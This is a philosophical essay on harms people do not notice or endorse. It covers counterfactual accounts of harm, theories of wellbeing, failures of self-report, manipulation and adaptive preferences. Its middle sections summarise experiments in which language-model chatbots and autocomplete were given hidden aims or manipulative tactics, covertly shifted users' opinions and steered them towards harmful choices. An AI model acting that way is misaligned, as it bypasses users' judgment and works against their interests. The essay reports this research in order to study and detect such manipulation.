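# Harms that the person harmed does not notice or approves of

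## What does it mean to be harmed without knowing it, or while approving of it?

People can be harmed without noticing it, or while approving of it. Philosophers mostly treat both cases as puzzles about what makes a life go well. They also matter in practice, because doctors, courts, economists and, more recently, AI developers find out whether something has hurt people largely by asking them or watching what they choose. A person's statements, ratings and choices about how something affected them are called self-reports, or first-person reports. They are usually good evidence, but they can be wrong in these cases.

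Suppose a bank clerk steals four pounds a month from a customer who never reads her statements. After twenty years he has taken 960 pounds, and she has not noticed. If this harms her, it is an unnoticed harm, which is a harm whose existence or cause the harmed person is unaware of. Now suppose a man of fifty has spent nearly all his free time since he was twenty on a single online game. He knows roughly how many hours he has played, he enjoys it, and he says he would do the same again. His sister thinks he missed out on friends, a marriage and a trade because of it. If she is right, this is an endorsed harm, which is a harm that comes from something the person knows about and approves of.

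Both examples raise three questions that are easy to confuse: whether there is a harm at all, who is in a position to tell, and who, if anyone, may do something about it. The sister could be right that her brother is being harmed and still not be entitled to hide his computer.

### Harm as a comparison

To harm someone, on the account that most of the debate starts from, is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the formal version: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than they are as a result of it. "Closest" means most similar to the actual world. As a subtraction:

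harm of the event = wellbeing without the event − wellbeing with the event

A positive result is a harm, and a negative result is a benefit. The formula does not include what the person notices or likes, so the customer's ignorance and the gamer's approval matter only if they change how well that person's life goes. Under this definition, people can therefore be harmed without noticing it or while approving of it. Contentment alone shows little about whether someone has been harmed, because a person like the gamer can be doing perfectly well and still be doing worse than he would have done otherwise.

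The account has a well-known problem, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack moments before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the subtraction comes to about zero, and the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Immerman reports in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest giving up the account, and perhaps the notion of harm with it. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who found "a mess" when he reviewed the attempts to define harm.

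Hanna responds by distinguishing overall harm from harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, since it cuts him open, but benefits him overall. The heart attack likewise harms Batman in a respect, because it hurts and belongs to a group of events that together deprive him of the rest of his life, but it doesn't make him worse off overall. This seems about right for Batman but works less well for a case that Hanna takes from Alastair Norcross, in which a man called Knight chokes a philosopher, Phil, in a rage. Anger management has taught Knight some restraint, and without it he would have dismembered Phil. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened therefore implies that the choking benefited Phil. To avoid this, Hanna compares the outcome of a free act like Knight's with the condition Phil would have been in had Knight not tried to hurt him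 at all. This assumes that people who act freely could have done otherwise, which Hanna admits is controversial. The account still has defenders, including Feit (2023), who extends it at book length in *Bad things*.

Preemption also matters in realistic cases. Had the gamer's favourite game never existed, he might have spent the same thirty years on another one. Comparing his actual life with the life he would otherwise have had would then imply that the game did not harm him. Anyone who claims that an influence harmed a person therefore needs to give some account of what would have replaced it.

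Harming someone also differs from wronging them, in the sense of violating their rights. A drunk driver who speeds past a tent at night, missing it by inches, wrongs the camper asleep inside but leaves him no worse off. Harm can also occur without a wrong. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg notes that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though only people can invade someone's interests in the way that concerns the law. Feinberg's Volenti Principle, which Gerald Dworkin examines in *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011), holds that conduct to which a person has fully consented cannot wrongfully harm them. A boxer whose nose is broken in a fight he agreed to is still harmed, but he has no complaint against his opponent.

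Hanna thinks people routinely confuse harm with wrongdoing and are readier to call an act harmful when they think it wrong. In cases of secret theft, some of the feeling that the customer *must* have lost something may be disgust at the clerk.

### What could make her worse off?

The subtraction requires a theory of wellbeing, which is a theory of what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the three standard families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

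For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so a person can be harmed without noticing if she loses pleasure she would otherwise have had. If the customer would have spent the stolen 960 pounds on a holiday she enjoyed, the theft harmed her even if she never finds out. But if the money would have sat in her account until she died, the theft did not affect her experience and so did not harm her. A person can also be harmed by a life he approves of, if he would have enjoyed another more. The gamer may be wrong about which life would have been more pleasant. But if nothing else would have pleased him as much, then on this view his sister is wrong to think he was harmed, whatever he missed.

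Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The desire has to come true, and *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), from the Happier Lives Institute, stresses that this is different from feeling that it has. A person can therefore easily be harmed without noticing. If the customer wanted all her savings to go to her nephew, the clerk frustrated that desire, and she is worse off even if she dies believing that it came true. According to the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, a classical utilitarian, who counts only experiences, would not consider a frustrated desire a harm if the person never learns about it, but a preference utilitarian such as R. M. Hare would.

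Endorsed harm is much harder for desire theorists to explain, because a person who approves of their life seems to be getting what they want. Derek Parfit illustrated the problem with an imaginary drug that gives no pleasure, is free and always available, and causes a strong craving every morning that brings suffering if the addict doesn't satisfy it. If wellbeing were the sum of a person's satisfied desires, addiction would make them better off by adding one more satisfied desire each day. Desire theorists can respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

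That move fails for someone whose desires about his whole life rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no conception of either job. His life might well have gone better outside, and desire theorists explain this by appealing to what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. But the encyclopedia argues that a desire theory can count only desires a person actually has, so giving the monk something he would want *if* informed does nothing for him until he comes to want it. Information may also leave a person's desires unchanged. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that, if she really is informed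 and not neurotic, counting grass is the best life for her. Anyone who agrees can say that very few of the things informed adults approve of for themselves are harmful to them.

Objective list theorists say that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in their own right. Someone can lose these without noticing or without minding, so both kinds of harm are possible on this view. Critics call it élitist because it implies that people are missing out on things they neither enjoy nor want. Some theorists partly concede the point and adopt a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits only those who enjoy it or want it. The gamer could still be harmed on the hybrid view. He doesn't want close friends now, but without the game he might have had them and been glad of them, and that is the life his actual one is compared with.

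The deepest disagreement about endorsed harm is between subjective and objective theories of well-being. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines subjective theories as those on which something is good or bad for you only if you have the right attitude towards it, or would have it under idealised conditions. Including idealised attitudes raises the question of how much a person can be idealised before the attitudes are no longer theirs.

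### The machine and the betrayal

Two thought experiments test whether anything beyond experience can matter to how well a life goes. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a device that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, and doesn't know they are in a tank. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in for life and gives three reasons: we want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, we want to be a certain sort of person, and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. A later version, from 1989, adds a case without a machine. An artist never finds out that critics and friends only pretend to admire the work he is proud of, that his partner has secret affairs, and that his children, who seem to love him, detest him. Nozick thinks few parents would wish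 that life on a child, however good it felt.

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, had already asked about a man whose friends betray him and who never learns of it. If what you don't know can't hurt you, this man has suffered no misfortune. Nagel thinks we are unhappy to discover a betrayal because it is bad to be betrayed, rather than the other way around. If betrayal were bad only because people suffer when they discover it, it would be hard to see why the news should upset anyone.

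Hedonists have decent answers. In the one that the Stanford entry considers strongest, they accept that these intuitions are compelling and explain why in hedonist terms. People who chase pleasure directly tend to miss it. Those who believe that friendship and achievement matter for their own sake throw themselves into both, and probably enjoy life more as a result. So we should expect to believe strongly that reality matters, even if pleasure were the only thing that mattered. Hedonists can also answer Nagel by distinguishing harming from wronging. They can say that the betrayed man is upset to learn that his friends *wronged* him, which is reasonable whether or not it made his life worse.

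The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants in a study by Dan Weijers were averse to plugging in, as were 71% in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that used a shorter version of the story. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had ignored the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Felipe De Brigard told small groups of students that they were *already* in a machine and asked whether they wanted to return to reality. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to return when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when it was life in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people favour whatever life they already have. This weakens the machine as an argument against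 hedonism, but it does little to support hedonism, since someone who cared only about pleasure would presumably have chosen the life in Monaco.

The minority who would plug in are more relevant here, because they may be approving of something that harms them. If someone wants the machine and understands what it is, a desire theorist has to say that their life goes better inside it, and a hedonist agrees. Nozick disagrees, because he holds that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters. His explanation therefore supports an objective theory of well-being, although the machine is often taught as a reason to move from hedonism to a desire theory.

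Nagel also describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining wants, and he does not mind his condition. Most people would still call this a terrible misfortune for the man himself. Nagel's explanation amounts to the counterfactual comparison, because the loss is plain when we consider the man he was and the man he could be now. Nagel also recognizes that such comparisons might have limits, since blindness is no misfortune for a mole. At some point a better life must be too remote a possibility for missing it to count as a loss, but Nagel does not say where that point lies.

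The two thought experiments weaken hedonism somewhat but do not refute it. Little of what follows depends on refuting it, because a hedonist already accepts that people can be harmed without noticing, when they are deprived of pleasure, and while approving, when they misjudge what they would have enjoyed.

### Why start with what people say?

People can fail to notice harms to themselves, but there are three good reasons to trust their reports to some degree. These reasons are easy to confuse.

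People have access to their own experience that nobody else has; only they feel their toothache, for example. They also tend to know their own aims, so they can tell whether a job or a marriage is giving them what they wanted. And within wide limits, they have the authority to decide how to live.

A person can lack any one of these while having the others: knowledge of how they feel, knowledge of what they want, knowledge of the relevant facts, and the right to decide. A woman asked in June how she felt in January has to reconstruct the answer, so her access to those feelings is poor, though she may know exactly what she wants from life. A law student can know better than anyone how bored he is and still be mistaken in thinking that he wants to be a lawyer, when he wants his father's approval. A ten-year-old knows better than anyone whether his tooth hurts, but his parents decide about the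 dentist. A smoker who badly underestimates his risk of cancer is wrong about the facts but still has the right to smoke.

The smoker shows that a person's authority to decide isn't evidence that they are right. On theories of wellbeing, the Stanford entry similarly points out that someone could hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and also accept a strict ban on interfering with them. When others may step in is a separate question that needs its own arguments.

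A person's access to their own experience and knowledge of their own aims are limited evidence of whether something harmed them. "This made my life worse" is a causal claim that compares the life the speaker has lived with one they haven't. Privileged access covers, at best, the person's current wellbeing. They have to estimate how well the other life would have gone, as anyone else would, though often with better information about themselves.

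### Six ways a report can fail

To discount a person's report about whether they were harmed, observers need a reason, other than their own disagreement, to think that something specific went wrong with it. If disagreement were enough, nobody could ever successfully deny having been harmed. There are at least six things that could have gone wrong.

In the simplest case, the person is missing facts. There is nothing wrong with the judgment of the bank's customer or the betrayed man, and both would change their reports as soon as they learned the truth.

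A person can know all the facts about their own life and still be unable to compare it with life without the influence. The orphan monk is in this position. Telling him that gardeners exist won't help much, because he would need to spend a season in the garden to make the comparison. The gamer partly shares this problem, since he has never lived as an adult without the game.

Sometimes people lack a concept for what is happening to them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job after a professor sexually harassed her, at a time when the term "sexual harassment" did not exist. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, Wood was at a loss, according to an account by Susan Brownmiller that Nick Willis quotes in an article for the University of Canberra. Women later coined the term while planning a public meeting about such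 behaviour. Fricker calls it a hermeneutical injustice when a group has had little say in forming the shared vocabulary and its members therefore cannot make an important experience intelligible to others, or sometimes to themselves. Wood knew that something was badly wrong, or she would not have left, but she could not say what kind of wrong it was. An official could easily have taken her silence to mean that there was nothing to report.

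An experience can change the standard a person uses to judge it. Imagine a man who joins a sales firm where only money counts. Ten years later, he remembers his old evenings with friends but calls them a waste of time. He knows the facts, can compare his old life with his new one, and can describe the difference. But he learned his current standard from the job he is judging, so his approval is weaker evidence that the job is good for him than it seems. His old standard wasn't necessarily the right one. Preferences that people form under deprivation, which philosophers call adaptive preferences, raise a version of this problem.

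A person's capacity to recognize a harm may be undeveloped or impaired. Nagel's injured man cannot grasp what he has lost because he has lost the abilities he would need to grasp it. Young children are better off, since most of them will later be able to look back and judge. Reports from people in these positions still matter, because a child or a patient with dementia can be entirely reliable about pain and fear even when they cannot judge what their next ten years should hold.

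Finally, the effect may be too small to perceive. A machinist in a noisy workshop loses a little hearing every year, but never enough in one day to notice. If asked every day for thirty years, he would truthfully say he had noticed no change since the day before, though a hearing test would have detected the loss long before he did.

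## Can people be manipulated without finding out?

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or misusing a person's judgment. Manipulators can deliberately cause several of the failures just described by keeping facts from someone or changing the standard she judges by, and they usually have a motive to stop her noticing. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and the answer partly determines whether she could report what happened.

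### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition. For example, a letting agent might tell Priya, who is viewing a flat, that another couple will sign for it at four o'clock. The couple doesn't exist. Priya signs at three, and that evening she tells a friend how helpful the agent was. On this account, her praise is no evidence against manipulation, because the trick would have failed if she had seen through it. She may find out later and complain, but victims can't report hidden influence while it is working, so a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of how common it is.

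Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can also happen in the open. A father sighs down the phone that he'll be fine on his own at Christmas. His daughter knows exactly what he is doing, but feels guilty anyway and books the train. Most people would call this manipulative, although he has hidden nothing. Klenk thinks manipulators are alike in being careless. They use whatever will move the other person, without caring whether it shows her good reasons. The daughter can report the manipulation because she has known her father for forty years. She would find it harder with a stranger, because carelessness lies in the influencer's attitude. If a conscientious doctor and a cynical supplement salesman frightened her with the same sentence about cholesterol, she might remember every word and still not know which of them had manipulated her.

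Robert Noggle surveys the wider debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, where he groups accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. An influence that bypasses reason altogether may leave the target with nothing to notice. Trickery puts her in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Nobody can hold a belief while seeing that it is false, so Priya can't report the trick until she stops believing in the other couple. Emotions are different, since the daughter can know that her guilt is misplaced and still feel it. And people generally notice pressure, such as nagging, because it works by being unpleasant. So people can be manipulated without finding out on all of these accounts except perhaps the last, though only Susser and his colleagues make it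 part of the definition. (The philosopher Ben Colburn uses a similar idea of covert influence to explain what is wrong with some preferences that people form under deprivation.)

These accounts were written with human manipulators in mind, and it isn't obvious that software intends anything or cares about anyone's reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AI output as manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in a way that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour and to degrade her decision-making. Their definition doesn't mention intention or secrecy, so a company could sell a manipulative chatbot without anyone having meant to manipulate customers.

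### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm is the damage that the method of influence does to her autonomy or ability to reason. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, someone might develop an eating disorder after a chatbot gives her sound reasons to eat better. In their view, manipulation always involves process harm, even if it turns out well, as it would if Priya loved the flat.

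Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that manipulation causes outcome harm only if it succeeds in changing what a person believes or does *and* the change is bad for her. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is based on outcomes, since it applies only where significant harm occurs or is likely. Google DeepMind, where Akbulut and most of her colleagues work, has used both approaches. King (2026), in a company post about the study titled *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, defines harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices. That definition would exclude Priya if the flat suits her, but the study would count her as harmed.

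El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories helps one person but endangers another who is already underweight. They also expect process harm to lead to bad outcomes, because people whose judgment has been impaired will tend to make worse choices. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Opinions that move while people write

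*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people overlook influences on their own opinions. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,582 participants and preregistered both, meaning they fixed their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second used a program in which the language model GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. A third read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

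In a survey afterwards, people who had used the autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written unaided. The list had a weaker effect. About 30% of autocomplete users accepted none of the suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the program's, while the control group's opinions did not change.

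Most of the people who saw biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Some were presumably right, because the average can shift by half a point even if many people haven't changed their views at all. The comparison with the control group makes it likely that many others were wrong, but it can't show which ones. The participants couldn't have found out by introspection either, because it doesn't reveal what they would have thought without the assistant.

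The researchers also told some participants that the suggestions were biased before they started writing, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. This challenges the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because the suggestions still influenced people who knew they were biased. Defenders of that view can reply that these people still didn't know how the suggestions influenced them.

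Warnings do help in some settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which people classified tissue samples with help from an AI that got some of them wrong. People who were warned about errors were less likely to pick up the AI's bias. But someone on her guard can check much less in an essay about fracking than in a tissue sample, which has a correct classification she can look for.

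None of this shows that the autocomplete harmed anyone. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term. To show outcome harm, they would need to follow people long enough to see whether the shift lasted and affected their behavior. They would also need some basis for calling the new opinion worse than the old one, such as what the same people concluded after reading both sides at leisure.

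### Advisers with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring bad outcomes, because they decided beforehand which choices were bad. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with one of three chatbots and rated the options again. The first chatbot's aim was to help, the second had a hidden aim of steering participants towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a set of manipulation techniques from psychology.

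People switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of financial decisions with the plain manipulative chatbot, 59.6% with the manipulative chatbot that had techniques, and 28.3% with the helpful one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the plain manipulator and 35.8% for the helpful chatbot.) In the emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The differences between the manipulative chatbots and the helpful one are between medium and large by Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages. The techniques barely changed how often people switched, so a hidden aim seems to have been enough.

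More than three quarters of participants in each manipulated group described their chatbot as helpful. Sabour and colleagues infer that most were unaware of its intent, but this may not follow, since a customer can find a salesman helpful while knowing that he earns commission. The study did not ask people directly whether they suspected an ulterior motive. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of participants with the plain manipulator mentioned signs of one, as did 28.9% of those with the chatbot that used techniques. Fewer than 10% did so in any emotional condition. More people probably noticed than these figures show, because people don't volunteer everything they notice.

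Some of the "harmful" options are easy to accept as harmful, such as paying for a product that doesn't exist. Calling others harmful depends on a theory of how people should cope. For instance, the researchers counted venting one's feelings as harmful, but it may leave some people better off. To show actual harm, a study would have to follow people making real decisions and check later whether they lost money, damaged a friendship or wished they had chosen differently.

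Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave a view on a public policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read cards slanted towards one side. The others talked with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics with half of this group. With the other half, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Because the cards were slanted too, the comparison shows what a conversation adds to ordinary one-sided reading, which is a more realistic substitute for the model's influence than reading nothing.

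The model outdid the cards most clearly on finance and least on health, where people who talked with the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for tactics and 8.8% when they did not. The more manipulative version sometimes changed more minds, but on most measures the two versions did not differ significantly, which suggests that process harm does not reliably lead to outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's beliefs, and disparaging another group with more, though these correlations do not show that the tactics caused the difference. People may notice and resist attempts to frighten them or make them feel guilty, but the study did not test this.

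Akbulut and colleagues measure changes in belief and behaviour, which are a rough proxy for outcome harm. The model argued for the risky fund with some people and for the safe fund with others, and the measure counts successful persuasion in either direction, although at most one of the funds can have been the worse choice for any particular saver. To find out which, the researchers would need to know things like how soon the saver needs the money. They would also need to vary the model's tactics, because their measure includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments. As they say, causing real harm to participants would be indefensible, so experiments cannot go much further, and direct evidence of serious outcomes will probably have to come from outside the laboratory.

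### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

People who notice manipulation can still give in to it, as the daughter did. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to point manipulation out as it happens. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, an interface called DISARM flagged manipulative replies for 238 of the participants, who could open a flag to see the tactic and the aim behind it. The other 250 used the same chatbot without flags.

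On a 100-point scale, people without flags moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was pushing, and people with flags moved 3.3, a difference of about half a standard deviation. People without flags also mostly trusted the chatbot, rating its good intentions at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those with flags.

The flags lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they lowered people's intention to act on its advice. With flags on the screen, about 40% of messages just continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. Smith and colleagues therefore treat recognising manipulation and resisting it as separate. A person can notice that a chatbot is manipulating her and still take its advice, or reject the advice without suspecting anything. So people's reports that they could tell what a chatbot was doing are weak evidence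 that it failed to influence them.

It is unclear why these flags worked when the warnings about biased autocomplete did not. The flags pointed to particular sentences as people read them, and Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may need that kind of help. But the two studies used different tasks, and Smith and colleagues tested all parts of their interface together.

The flags also drew on the chatbot's private plan for each reply, which nobody could see in ordinary life. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an automated classifier hardly agreed with them at all. So outsiders who read a conversation may find manipulation nearly as hard to identify as the person in it does. Like Carmita Wood, one person who tried an early version noticed something wrong but could not say what it was, and recalled "the feeling that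 it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

Like the others, this study does not show that people were harmed. It measured beliefs immediately after one conversation, but not whether people kept the new belief, acted on it and were worse off as a result.

### Is unnoticed influence harmful in itself?

On the comparative account, changing a person's mind without her knowledge harms her only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the new opinion may be true, trivial or welcome. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which a model tried to persuade people to agree less with a misconception. People who thought the model was politically biased were harder to persuade, so their suspicion may have protected a false belief. A childless man who becomes half a point more favourable to standardized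 tests, and never votes or speaks on the subject, has not obviously lost anything. Someone might be glad that an assistant nudged her towards a kinder view of her neighbours, perhaps even after learning how it happened. Whether she is still glad once she knows is one way to test whether the new view is really hers.

Those who believe in process harm will reply that bypassing someone's judgment is bad for her whatever she ends up believing. Whether it harms her depends on the theory of wellbeing. Desire theorists can call it a harm if she wants to make up her own mind, as most people do, and objective list theorists can if they put autonomy on their list. Hedonists can't, unless the manipulation reduces her pleasure or causes her pain.

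The objection is stronger if it says that manipulation *wrongs* people. The letting agent wronged Priya by lying to her even if she is happy in the flat, just as the drunk driver wronged the camper he missed. Noggle calls manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Treating it as a wrong also explains why people resent manipulation that did them good. But a wrong requires a wrongdoer. A company that deliberately biases its autocomplete is an obvious candidate, but if the bias arose during training without anyone knowing, there may be no one to blame, or only someone who should have checked.

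Both versions of the reply assume that the influence bypassed the person's judgment, but her failure to notice it doesn't establish that. People forget where most of their opinions came from, including those they formed by listening to good arguments. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the autocomplete researchers, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations". Whether he is right depends on how the suggestions worked. They may have made one side's arguments easier to recall, in which case participants were still weighing reasons, though from a lopsided selection. Or participants may have inferred their opinions from their own essays, which the software had helped to write, and that is much closer to a trick. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between such explanations.

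## Do preferences formed under deprivation hide harm?

People's circumstances can change what they want without anyone trying to influence them. Someone who has always had few options may come to want little beyond them. These are called adaptive preferences, and they often form without the person noticing. If a woman with very little says she is content, she may be right, but she may also be content because she has had so little.

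### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after Aesop's fable about a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The fox doesn't realize that he stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

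Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person knows her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A violinist who loses a finger might take up conducting and work at loving it. Like the fox, she stops wanting what she can't have, but Elster thinks only the fox's kind of change threatens autonomy.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees but finds that Elster never properly explains the difference. The difference can't just be that the violinist changed consciously, since most preferences form unconsciously, including the wish to go to bed when tired. Elster also suggests that character planners are guided by preferences about what to want, whereas mere drives push the fox. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A wife who was brought up to be obedient doesn't want to wash the dishes,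 but she wants to be rid of such disobedient wishes. If she succeeds, a preference about her preferences will have changed what she wants, as in character planning. But she may have that preference only because her society offers so little to independent women.

### Sen's widows

The economist Amartya Sen used adaptation to criticise utilitarian measures of welfare, which rely on how satisfied people are or how far they get what they want. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) describes Sen's evidence from India in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. When asked about their health, 48.5% of widowers called it "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did, although malnutrition and related illnesses were more common among the widows. An official who assigned doctors according to these answers would have sent nearly all of them to the men. Sen argued that the women had learned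 to expect less food and worse health, and so were satisfied with less.

The figures show that the widows' answers were a poor guide to their health, but not why. Some widows may have compared themselves with other widows, or thought it improper to complain to a stranger. In either case, they could still have wanted to be well.

Later Indian surveys raise the same difficulty. Kerala has high living standards for India and is known for long life expectancy, but its people report the most illness of any state. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*, the rate there was 294 per thousand people in 2018, compared with 79 in India as a whole. Part of the gap is probably real, because Kerala's population is older, and part may arise because people there see doctors more often and so learn of more illnesses. Expectations may explain some of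 the rest. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings of their own health with objective indicators and found that region generally affected how women perceived their health.

Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers with diagnostic tests on the same people. Substantially fewer people reported hypertension and lung disease than the tests found. But people can have high blood pressure for years without symptoms, so many of them probably didn't know they had it, rather than having adapted to it. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality well. Sen's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone when dividing up resources, but it doesn't make them worthless.

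### Jayamma

One of the best-known examples in the debate is Jayamma, a woman in her sixties from Trivandrum in Kerala, whom the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes in *Feminism and International Development*. For about forty-five years Jayamma carried bricks on her head to a kiln, twenty at a time and 500 to 700 a day, and she never earned more than five rupees a day. Men did this work for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter and paid up to twice as much. The employers never considered women for these jobs or let them learn the skills. After Jayamma retired, the village office refused her a widow's pension because she had able-bodied sons, though they did not support her.

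In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) presents Jayamma as seeming to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. But in the longer portrait, Jayamma "feels she has a bad deal" and sees no way of changing it. She also refuses to become a servant because she thinks servants ally themselves with an enemy class. So she knew she was badly off and could think politically about her position, but she apparently did not think she had a right to the same chances as the men.

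This is far from contentment. Nussbaum's chapter of the same title, published a year earlier, opens with a purer case from a story by Rabindranath Tagore. A wife recalls a doctor who assumed that the squalor of the women's quarters caused the women constant pain. She says he was wrong, because neglect does not seem unjust to people who think little of themselves, and so it doesn't hurt them.

Jayamma's job and her acceptance of it also need separate assessments. The job harmed her compared with a life in which she learned to mould bricks, earned more and avoided the strain on her neck. It is less clear that her acceptance harmed her. If anger would not have opened the better jobs to women, acceptance probably spared her some misery. But it could have harmed her a great deal if there had been a women's union nearby that she never thought of joining. An adaptive preference can therefore hide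 a harm that something else caused, whether or not the preference itself does any harm.

### Hidden explanations, bad preferences or bad options?

Colburn thinks that adaptation damages autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. People don't decide for themselves if their preferences result from covert influence, which can explain a preference only while it is hidden from the person who has it. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience think they want ice cream because it is delicious. If they learn about the frames, they will either find some other reason to want it or see the desire as a foreign craving, so the frames will no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he sees that he believes it only because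 he can't reach them. The violinist, however, can still prefer conducting when she knows exactly why she took it up.

On this account, how to judge Jayamma's case depends on why she accepted her position. If she accepted it because she saw no way out, and would say so, nothing was hidden and she was not adapting like the fox. If she accepted it because she believed women are unsuited to moulding bricks, and only because she had never seen a woman allowed to try, the influence was covert. Nussbaum's portrait fits the first explanation better, though it doesn't rule out the second.

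Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. Covert influence, like manipulation, also need not leave anyone worse off. A man rejected by his first love may unconsciously talk himself out of loving her, then be happily married to someone else for thirty years. The explanation for his change of heart is as hidden as the fox's, but it is hard to see how the change harmed him.

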